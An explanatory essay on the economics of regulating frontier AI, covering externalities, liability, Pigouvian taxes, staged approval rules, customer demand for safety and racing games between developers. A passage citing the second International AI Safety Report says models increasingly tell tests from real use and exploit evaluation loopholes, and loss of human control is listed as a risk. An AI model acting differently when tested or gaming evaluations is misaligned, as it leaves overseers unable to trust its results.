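# The case for regulating AI development now, and how private and collective interests diverge

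## The argument for regulating now and who disputes it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies working at or near that level, called frontier developers, largely decide for themselves how powerful a model to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, officials and heads of AI companies have argued that governments should take over some of these decisions before a disaster forces them to.

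The main argument for regulating now is economic. A developer that releases a strong model early gains customers and revenue. If criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Critics reply that early rules will be poorly targeted and slow useful work, and may protect the largest companies or let China take the lead.

### Externalities, liability and advance regulation

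An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make a decision or trade with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains $10 million by releasing a model three months early. Skipping three months of tests adds $15 million of expected damage to strangers, of which the developer would have to pay only $2 million. Early release leaves the developer $8 million better off and society as a whole $5 million worse off. A developer that had to pay the full $15 million, and so internalised the harm, would wait. But if the early model also leads to a drug that brings strangers $6 million worth of better health, the release leaves society $1 million better off, and a rule against it would be a mistake.

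Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is one way to make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause. It doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong. It works less well when victims cannot trace their loss to a particular model, and it stops working once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a catastrophe than for a smaller accident that would also have ruined it. Its effect also depends on what victims must prove. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless.

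Advance regulation means rules that apply before harm occurs. Disclosure rules are the lightest form. They require a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Testing rules go further by requiring someone, often an outsider, to examine a model for particular dangers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) propose giving external auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development, instead of waiting until shortly before release. Licensing requires a developer to get permission first, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

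The strictest rules limit how fast AI develops. They range from pacing, which deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, to outright bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, condemned the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing.

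### The six steps

Stated as a chain, the case for advance regulation now runs as follows.

1. AI progress is fast and hard to predict.
2. Some of the possible harms are large and hard to undo.
3. Developers do not bear all of those harms.
4. Competition and voluntary commitments (public promises that no law obliges a company to keep) do not close the gap.
5. Delay makes the problem harder.
6. Workable rules would do more good than harm.

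The argument for regulating now rests on two factual claims, that AI progress is fast and that it is hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues reported that spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, those rates imply that the effective computing behind the leading models was growing about tenfold a year. The researchers also pointed out that developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. If progress turned out to be slow, legislators could respond to each harm as it appeared. There might still be a good case for regulation, but it would not require acting now. Fast but predictable progress would also be easier to handle, because legislators could write rules in advance.

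The size of the harms is harder to estimate. Those that most worry Bengio and colleagues include large-scale cybercrime, easier access to pandemic pathogens and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems that act on their own. Nobody can measure how often unprecedented events happen, so evidence about present models supports only part of the argument. The rest depends on judgement about how likely such events are and how much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on exactly how the extreme risks would arise. If all the harms turn out to be modest and reversible, liability could deal with most of them, probably at lower cost than regulation.

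Who bears the harm is again a question of fact. For the very largest harms, it is nearly certain that others would bear some of it, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Bengio and colleagues warn of companies, militaries and governments "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences". The answer is less obvious for moderate harms, because the developer faces lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. If those losses equalled the full harm, the developer's own interest would already call for the right amount of caution, and governments would only need to correct its honest mistakes.

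A gap between private and public interest does not require a law if something else closes it. Bengio and colleagues doubt that competition will, arguing that without better safety methods, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who take that risk. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, similarly criticizes companies for cutting or sidelining safety teams to get products to market. The record of what companies do under pressure can settle this point. If they keep their promises, a legislature could leave those promises voluntary or write them into law with little burden on anyone.

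The claim about delay mixes fact and judgement, and it can support either side. Just Security recalls the dilemma that David Collingridge described half a century ago. Early in a technology's life, control is easy but too little is known about the harms to justify it. Later the harms are plain, but control has become slow and expensive. Supporters of early rules stress the second problem, and opponents stress the first. Collingridge's own advice was to keep decisions flexible or reversible and to rely less on foresight. Bengio and colleagues come close to this when they propose requirements that take effect automatically once AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They also assert that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, a judgement their short paper does not try to quantify. If waiting does little harm, it is the better choice, because information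 arrives in the meantime.

The last of the six claims is that workable rules would do more good than harm. It requires the most judgement, and whether it is true depends heavily on the rule being proposed. A duty to publish test results imposes little burden and can be worth having even if the other claims are only partly true, but a ban on whole classes of models is justified only if nearly everything else in the argument is fully true. Someone can accept that AI is developing quickly, is dangerous and is badly governed by the market, and still oppose a particular law because they think the government will make things worse.

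Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, and treated the steps as independent, would give the whole argument only about a 26% chance of being right. That figure is probably too low because the steps are related. Fast progress makes delay more harmful and may make competition fiercer. Even 26% could be enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden and might prevent a very large loss, though it might not justify a more burdensome one.

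### From a pause to a power to block releases

The public argument took its present form on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, but no such pause followed.

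The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raises the questions of whether to automate all jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation, then states: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This argument rests on legitimacy and does not depend on externalities. On this view, even a company that paid for all the damage it caused would have no right to settle such questions for everyone else. The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing facilities, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes, and these requests have held up better than the call for a pause.

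Bengio and 24 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then proposed specific policies in a paper that they circulated in October 2023 and *Science* published on 20 May 2024. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of frontier models would have to produce safety cases, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system stays within acceptable limits. They also wanted governments to prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Small, predictable models would be exempt from most of these requirements. Bengio and his colleagues conceded that it was unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate the risks themselves,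 and partly for that reason they placed the burden of proof on companies.

US policy moved away from regulation for a while. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, and his officials began to reconsider only after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating what Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models, in which companies participate voluntarily.

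The same month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which explains why the company now wanted more than disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, partly to gather the evidence that better rules would need. In his account, Mythos supplied that evidence.

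Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before it flies commercially in the United States. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Either a public agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

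A company that asks for rules on its own product invites suspicion, but the essay also admits that Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards, has repeatedly failed in the way critics predict laws will. With a fixed list of requirements, Amodei writes, items that matter very little can easily consume 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. Amodei thinks the dangers are now definite enough for rules to target, but people who doubt that can cite his own company's experience.

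Demands then turned to slowing AI development. Semafor reported that 1,224 AI workers signed a petition in July 2026 for regulation to slow frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were asking the industry to slow down, and that Trump rejected their request two days later.

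### The opponents

David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now head of the president's panel of science and technology advisers, dismissed the September calls. Constantin reports that he told the companies to slow down themselves if they wished, since product liability and market pressure already constrain them. According to Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants new rules only where a clear market failure affects AI research and adoption or where legal uncertainty blocks important work. Advocates of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may launch new products without prior approval, hold that the internet flourished because officials were reluctant to require advance approval for new services. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* applies this argument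 to AI. Others fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that those who fear China expect a testing agency to hold back US companies while Chinese ones carry on, and that Sacks mocks such an agency as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers.

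These critics mostly accept that AI is moving quickly. Londoño, a Cato analyst, sees that speed as a reason for restraint, because rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. Sacks disputes the size of the danger, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm "is becoming a panic". He also argues that liability makes developers bear the consequences of their mistakes. That argument is more convincing for ordinary accidents with identifiable victims than for the catastrophes that worry Bengio and colleagues, who want both liability and advance regulation. Most of the other objections concern what rules would do in practice.

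The two sides make testable claims about regulatory capture. Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to favour proposals that burden frontier developers and spare smaller rivals, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. The Cato Institute contends that rules based on model size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers. An exemption does spare a company while it is small. Once the company grows enough to challenge the leaders, it faces the compliance costs with less money than they have, so Cato's worry has some force even where the exemption is generous. Just Security, which favours stronger governance, also suspects that the largest companies want friendly regulation partly to raise their competitors' costs. Still, a rule can reduce harm even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

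Some opponents do support legislation. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal statute that would preempt, or override, state laws, on the grounds that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

As of December 2026, federal review of frontier models in the United States is still voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, though the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty unclear. Members of the new Congress want heavier rules, but any bill must survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation (Londoño 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

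## Economic models of how a developer's interest departs from society's

In an example with invented figures, a developer can release a new model now and earn $10 billion, or test it for some months first and earn $8 billion. Testing lowers the chance of an accident that costs $200 billion from 2% to 0.5%. The developer can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt.

For the developer, releasing now is worth $10 billion minus 2% of $20 billion, or $9.6 billion. Testing first is worth $8 billion minus 0.5% of $20 billion, or $7.9 billion, so the developer releases now. For society, the loss is the full $200 billion, so releasing now is worth $6 billion and testing first is worth $7 billion, which makes testing first the better choice.

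Now suppose that the delay also costs users $3 billion, perhaps because patients wait longer for a treatment that the model helps to find. The developer would never have collected that money, so its own calculation doesn't change. For society, testing is now worth only $4 billion, and immediate release is the better choice.

| Value in billions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
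| To the developer | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| To society | 6 | 7 |
| To society, if delay costs users 3 | 6 | 4 |

Testing costs the developer $2 billion in earnings and lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, so the threat of paying damages would persuade it to test only if it could pay about $133 billion. Testing leaves society only $1 billion better off before counting users' losses from the delay, so it is a mistake if the delay costs users more than that. Economists call the gains users miss during the delay uncaptured benefits, because users would not have paid the developer for them.

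### A model with optimistic developers

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study the same choice when nobody knows how large the harm is and the developer expects less of it than society does. Their model has one developer, N households and two periods, the short run and the long run. A household that uses the AI gains a fixed benefit but may be harmed, for example if the system manipulates it into bad decisions. A household will pay at most the benefit minus the harm it expects to suffer. The developer has no competitors, so it charges exactly that price.

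Each user also does some harm to every household, including those that never touch the product. One example in the paper is social media that polarises voters and distorts elections. Total harm therefore grows with the number of users. Let v be the price that a user will pay and h the expected harm that one more user does to each household. Let s be the developer's own share of the harm, which is 0 if it suffers nothing and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. Then:

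- the developer releases the product if v is at least s × h, on its own estimate of h;
- society gains from the release if v is at least (N + s) × h, on society's estimate of h.

With a million households and a price of $100, society should stop adding users once an extra user does more than a hundredth of a cent of harm to each household, because a million such harms add up to $100. A developer that bears the same harm as one household keeps selling until the harm reaches $100 per household, a million times as much. Optimism widens the gap, because the developer also estimates h to be lower than society does.

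Guerreiro and colleagues treat the disagreement as honest. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who dismiss such fears as overblown. These examples show that experts disagree, but not that developers are more optimistic than others. Several heads of frontier developers have themselves warned of extreme dangers. Still, a chief executive can fear AI in general and be too confident about the model her own company is about to sell.

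The developer can begin with a beta test, a release to a limited group of users that may reveal how harmful the product is. If m people take part, and k people would guarantee a result, the chance of learning this is (m/k)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The first few testers therefore add the most to that chance. If α is ½ and k is 10,000, a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of success, and a test on 2,500 people has a 50% chance.

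The best number of testers depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from knowing more to the immediate net cost of adding one tester. The developer's ratio is higher than society's because the developer leaves out most of the harm to others and expects favorable results. With α at ½, the best size of the test grows with the square of the ratio, so a developer whose ratio is twice society's wants four times as many testers. A developer that suffers none of the harm skips testing and sells to everyone at once, as long as people will pay. Real developers evidently do not behave quite this way. Anthropic chose to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a beta test of the kind they describe.

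### Why a tax can fail

The textbook remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. The tax equals the harm an activity does to others, so that the activity's private cost matches its social cost. A government can collect it after the harm happens, in which case it works like liability, or in advance, based on the harm it expects.

In the model, a tax charged after harm occurs works perfectly if the developer shares society's beliefs and can pay whatever it owes, but it can fail if the developer is too optimistic. If the developer in the opening example had unlimited money but believed both risks were half their true size, 1% without testing and 0.25% with it, it would value immediate release at $8 billion and testing at $7.5 billion. It would therefore release immediately, even though it would have to pay for any damage in full. A developer that was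 certain its product was harmless would ignore the tax.

Collecting the tax in advance could solve this problem, because the government can then use its own estimate of the risk. It would charge $4 billion for an untested release and $1 billion for a tested one. If the developer owes nothing more after an accident, it keeps $6 billion without testing and $7 billion with testing, so it tests even if it is optimistic about the risk.

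Guerreiro and colleagues find that this remedy fails for two reasons when the developer bears part of the harm and can choose the size of a test. The developer underestimates its own share of the harm, so the tax has to make up for that. It also overvalues testing because it expects good news, so the tax has to discourage it from enrolling too many people. Both corrections depend on how optimistic the developer is, and more optimistic developers should pay more. This gives every developer a reason to claim that it is worried. A government that cannot observe developers' beliefs has to set one rate that suits the average, and the most optimistic developers will still test on too many people.

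A tax fails only in setting the size of the test. Once the test results are in, a tax can produce the right decision even if the developer's beliefs remain hidden. The government charges nothing if the product does more good than harm and takes all the revenue if it does more harm than good. Even the failure over test size depends on the tax rising in proportion to the number of users. In an appendix, the three economists construct a different tax that works as well as regulation. It is zero at exactly the right number of testers and takes away the developer's gains at any other number, so it is in effect a legal limit.

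A tax on harm can fail when the developer cannot pay it in full, even if everyone agrees about the risk. If the tax cannot exceed the developer's sales revenue, a tax charged after the harm gives the developer no reason to consider damage above that amount. A tax charged in advance still leads to the right final decision, but the developer again tests on too large a scale. Once the tax takes all the revenue from each tester, the government cannot charge for the remaining harm, while the developer still gains information. Compulsory insurance could help in principle, although some large insurers have been trying to exclude AI claims from company policies.

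### Test first, then approve or withdraw

The socially optimal policy in this model has two stages. In the first, the regulator assesses how uncertain the harm is. If the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the value to users, the regulator permits full release at once. Otherwise, it allows a test and caps the number of participants at the level that best balances the information gained against the harm done during the test.

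In the second stage, both sides see the results and the regulator decides again. It approves general release if the expected benefit now exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the product. If the test produces no information, the original doubts remain and the product stays off the market.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many testers as the cap allows. Each developer, however optimistic, therefore runs a test of the same size. The rule also doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, because it prevents the harmful release instead of charging for it.

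Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. But a sandbox is useful only if the firm can withdraw the product. When a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, the results of a trial come too late to affect that release. The best rule in the model is then a single decision to allow or forbid the release.

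### When a tax is enough

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favorable to taxes. In his model, companies across the economy choose between two rival technologies, A and B, and scientists choose which of them to improve. Either technology may be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Everyone agrees on the probability of harm. Under a technical condition on how research effort turns into success, a tax equal to the expected harm leads both companies and scientists to make the choices that are best for society.

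Gans's result is consistent with that of Guerreiro and colleagues, because his model leaves out the problems that make a tax fail in theirs. In his model, nobody has hidden beliefs, and the tax does not have to control the amount of experimentation because he sets up the first period so that private choices are already the right ones. A tax set in advance may well be enough where officials and developers broadly agree about a risk, but the argument for approval rules is stronger where they disagree.

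Gans also considers less capable governments. If officials can act only against a technology that has already proved harmful, and nobody can pay more than the gains from using it, then liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research comes last.

A tax does better than a ban because progress can make a harmful technology worth using. Suppose a technology does $15 of harm, and each advance adds $10 to the value of using it. Using it loses society $5 after one advance but gains society $5 after two. A $15 tax keeps people from using the early version and lets them use the later one, whereas a ban blocks both and leaves scientists no reason to work on the second advance. Liability has the further advantage of making companies consider what they might owe for harms that haven't happened yet. If officials instead tax technology A, which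 has already done damage, but not technology B, which hasn't yet, too many companies switch to B.

This ranking favours the opponents of advance regulation, but it applies to moderate harms. In Gans's main case the harm is never more than twice the value of a single advance, so even an early version yields enough to pay for at least half the damage, whereas the developer in the opening example could pay for a tenth. Gans writes that the case for bans grows stronger when the harm exceeds the value of even the improved technology.

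### What the models take for granted

Both models assume a regulator who wants what is best for society and knows enough to work it out. Gans calls this assumption standard in the literature. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure society's welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so their rule counts as the best policy even if the developer turns out to be right about the risk.

The opening example shows how much that matters. Leaving out the users' loss, the regulator might believe in the 2% and 0.5% risks while the developer believes in half of each. If the regulator is right, requiring the test gains society $1 billion. If the developer is right, immediate release is worth $8 billion and testing $7.5 billion, so the rule loses society $0.5 billion. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than a one in three chance that the regulator is right. That threshold is fairly low, but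 it rises quickly with the cost of delay.

A regulator also needs to know what the product is worth to users and how many testers it would take to reveal the harm. Officials may lack this information, and they may have interests of their own. An official who is blamed for accidents but never for delayed treatments will refuse approval too often, while one who hopes for a job in the industry will grant it too readily. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that regulatory capture is a significant risk and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation, but the calculations behind their result include neither.

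Their single seller causes another problem. It charges each user the full value of the product, so there are no uncaptured benefits, and an unregulated developer can only err by releasing too much. But some people get more from a chatbot than they pay for it. A regulator that could estimate such benefits could add them to its calculation and keep the two-stage rule. A tax could also account for them. With the $3 billion loss to users included, the government would charge $4 billion for an untested release and $1 billion for a tested one, but pay $3 billion for early access. The developer would then compare $9 billion with $7 billion and correctly choose to release.

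The approval rule also depends on a test that reveals the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that such testing has become harder because more models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A trial with real users avoids some of that problem, but the people a company invites are unlikely to include the criminals who would misuse its product.

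For some dangers, the number of users is a poor guide to the harm. Polarisation may grow steadily as more people use a product, but a single user with the right skills could start an epidemic. A cap of 1,000 testers offers little protection if one of them is that person. A cap also doesn't prevent damage that an AI model does while it is still inside the company. For these dangers, the case for advance rules needs a basis other than this economic model, and the rules might instead control who gets access or how a developer trains and stores its AI models.

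Guerreiro and colleagues do not claim that approval is always the best policy. They expect liability to work well where developers know much more than officials, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

### When customers pay for safety

None of these models gives customers who worry about harm to others any influence over the developer. In practice, much of the demand for AI comes from businesses with reputations to protect. If they will pay more for a safer AI system, the developer has a commercial reason to make one.

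Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when a developer's interest departs from society's. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

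The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for its model. The firms then decide how much to spend on their own further safety training, and finally compete for customers. Spending on safety reduces accidents, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge a higher fee for it. How much of that added value the provider keeps depends on its bargaining power.

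Suppose that $6 million of safety work by the provider would save each of its ten customers $1 million. If the provider can claim half of each saving through its fees, it earns back only $5 million and does not do the work, although it and its customers would together be $4 million better off. With twenty customers, it would earn back $10 million and do the work. A provider with many customers therefore has an incentive to invest in safety, but it can still spend too little because each customer negotiates separately, even though together they would be willing to pay more.

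Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than they would if they acted together. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's accident costs raises its own profit 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's total profit.

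Adding firms can reduce safety, though, because each firm then sells less and has less to protect. In the same example, if doubling the safety data halves the accidents, going from two firms to five lowers the safety level each firm aims for by about 17%. The provider's own spending tends to rise with the number of customers, and with enough customers the total goes up again.

Tsoy's results imply that the market provides some safety on its own, but that rules can still be useful. A minimum standard has no effect if firms already meet it. If they don't, it raises safety, and a moderate standard can leave the industry better off by correcting the provider's low spending. A very strict one can lead firms to give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. Splitting existing liability between the firms and the provider changes almost nothing, because the provider recovers its share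 through higher fees. Whether anyone in the chain is liable at all matters much more.

Customers can also put pressure on developers by using less AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that gives AI systems access to its data and bears the losses if an attacker breaks in. More capable systems are more productive, but companies tend to give them wider access, which makes a break-in more damaging. Where losses are large and internal controls weak, a better system can lead the company to use AI less. For example, with a loss factor of 4 and an organisational readiness of 10, the most profitable level of use in Choi's formula is 8 at a capability of 1, falls to 7 at a capability of 4, and returns to 8 at a capability of 9. A developer that wants to sell its best models to such customers has to help them limit the damage from break-ins.

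Customers do not always protect themselves that well. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. Even a careful company weighs only its own losses when a break-in also hurts outsiders.

### Harms that customers do not feel

Tsoy excludes catastrophes from his model and focuses on smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Even then, an accident counts in the model only when it costs a business money, so market demand for safety depends on who is harmed. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning wider effects on society. The table lists the report's main risks and adds a judgement of how strongly paying customers would push a developer to reduce each one.

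| Risk | Who bears most of the loss | Pressure from paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | The customer and its clients | Strong, if they notice the errors |
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | Strangers | Weak, and the offender may be a customer |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Strangers, perhaps very many | Weak, for the same reason |
| Loss of human control | Potentially everyone | Weak, since each customer bears a tiny share |
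| Disruption of the labour market | Workers | Possibly negative, if customers want to save on wages |
| Weaker human autonomy | Users themselves | Weak, if they do not notice it |

Tsoy's theory best fits the problem of unreliable answers. A law firm whose software invents court rulings will soon look for another supplier. With malicious use, however, demand can favor weaker safeguards. A fraudster prefers a model that refuses nothing, and an honest customer may also dislike safeguards that sometimes block legitimate work. Those who would pay to prevent a cyberattack are its possible victims, and most of them have no contract with the developer whose model the attacker uses.

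People can also fail to notice harm to themselves, which economists call an internality. Guerreiro and colleagues mention early experimental evidence that people who rely on language models for writing may save effort now but weaken their memory and independent thought later. If users overlook such effects, they pay as much as they would for a harmless product, so the developer earns more and has even less reason to hold back. This widens the gap between private and social interest in the model, but the two-stage rule still reaches the optimum, provided the regulator notices the harm that users miss.

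Developers have some stake in the remaining harms because they depend on public trust. Bengio and colleagues observe that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, so a disaster that hurts only third parties could still cost the developer future sales. But frightened customers may avoid every company's models, even those of careful companies. A developer that prevents a disaster therefore protects its rivals' sales as well as its own but pays the whole expense itself, so it has less reason to spend on prevention than the industry as a whole would.

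## Models of competition between developers

A developer that takes time to prevent accidents may lose customers to faster rivals. Economists analyse such problems as games, in which each firm's earnings depend on what the others do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or release it fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If both are fast, each earns 3, because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and its careful rival earns 1. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, since it earns 8 instead of 5 against a careful rival and 3 instead of 1 against a fast one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers end up with 3 when both would prefer 5.

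A fine above 3 on going fast makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does. It cuts the payoff for going fast from 8 to below 5 against a careful rival, and from 3 to below 1 against a fast one. Neither firm then pays the fine, and each earns 2 more than it did without one, so a company can sincerely want regulation of its own industry. A fine between 2 and 3 would hold back only one of the firms, because going fast would still earn more against a careful rival.

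| What the firm does | It earns, if its rival is careful | It earns, if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 |
| Fast | 8 | 3 |
| Fast, with a fine of 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Fast, if its own losses cut the 8 to 4 | 4 | 3 |

These figures cover only the two firms. Makers of ordinary goods would also earn more if they agreed to compete less, but competition law forbids such agreements because they harm customers. So although both firms gain from a fine, society may not.

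### When developers would suffer too

One objection to the prisoner's dilemma is that a catastrophe could also ruin the developer that caused it. Suppose a fast developer's own expected losses cut its payoff against a careful rival from 8 to 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer now does better to be careful if its rival is careful (5 rather than 4), but still does better to be fast if its rival is fast (3 rather than 1). Two careful developers will therefore stay careful, and two fast ones will stay fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

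In an assurance game, a firm will be careful without the threat of a fine if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. With these figures, care is the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Trust, or inspectors who can verify what the rival is doing, could be enough to give it that confidence.

A firm that fears disaster may still race, because once its rival is racing, holding back gives it little protection from a disaster that can hit it anyway. If a shared disaster lowers both figures in the right-hand column by another 4, the figure for speed is still 2 higher.

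Which game the developers are in depends on what they would lose in a disaster, how likely they think one is, and how much they gain by being first. Suppose going fast alone earns 8 but adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the firm would lose 40. The expected loss is 4, so the firm nets 4, which is less than it gets if both firms are careful. It therefore prefers care if its rival is careful. A firm with only 20 to lose expects to net 6 and goes fast. So does a firm with 40 to lose that puts the added risk at five percentage points. If being first earns 12 instead of 8, a firm with 40 to lose nets 8 even at the ten-point estimate, and goes fast. Optimistic developers can therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma when better-informed ones would need only assurance that their rivals will be careful.

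Some developers talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks committed neither man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

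In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when profit alone would make two firms slow down. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can't sustain a race but can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, as in the assurance game. Faster safety research and more patient owners favour the slower pace, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed.

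Firms will tolerate a high level of risk. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the risk is constant, the two firms together do better by keeping pace only if racing carries a risk of ruin of more than about 10% a year. Below that, they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. The calculation counts only the firms' lost profits, but a disaster big enough to end the industry would presumably hurt other people too. So the objection that developers share the risk shows only that they have some reason for restraint, which may not be enough.

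Trust is also harder to establish than the simple game suggests. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms can only stop permanently and that the danger comes from developing AI further, not from using existing AI. In its model, the race ends at a definite point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and both know that both are rational. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, both may keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. If each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival will never stop, they always race to disaster.

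Better monitoring does not always help. When trust is moderate, quicker detection can tempt each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, though this temptation disappears once detection is fast enough. Secrecy about unreleased models is another obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. This is an argument for disclosure rules that cover internal models as well as those on sale.

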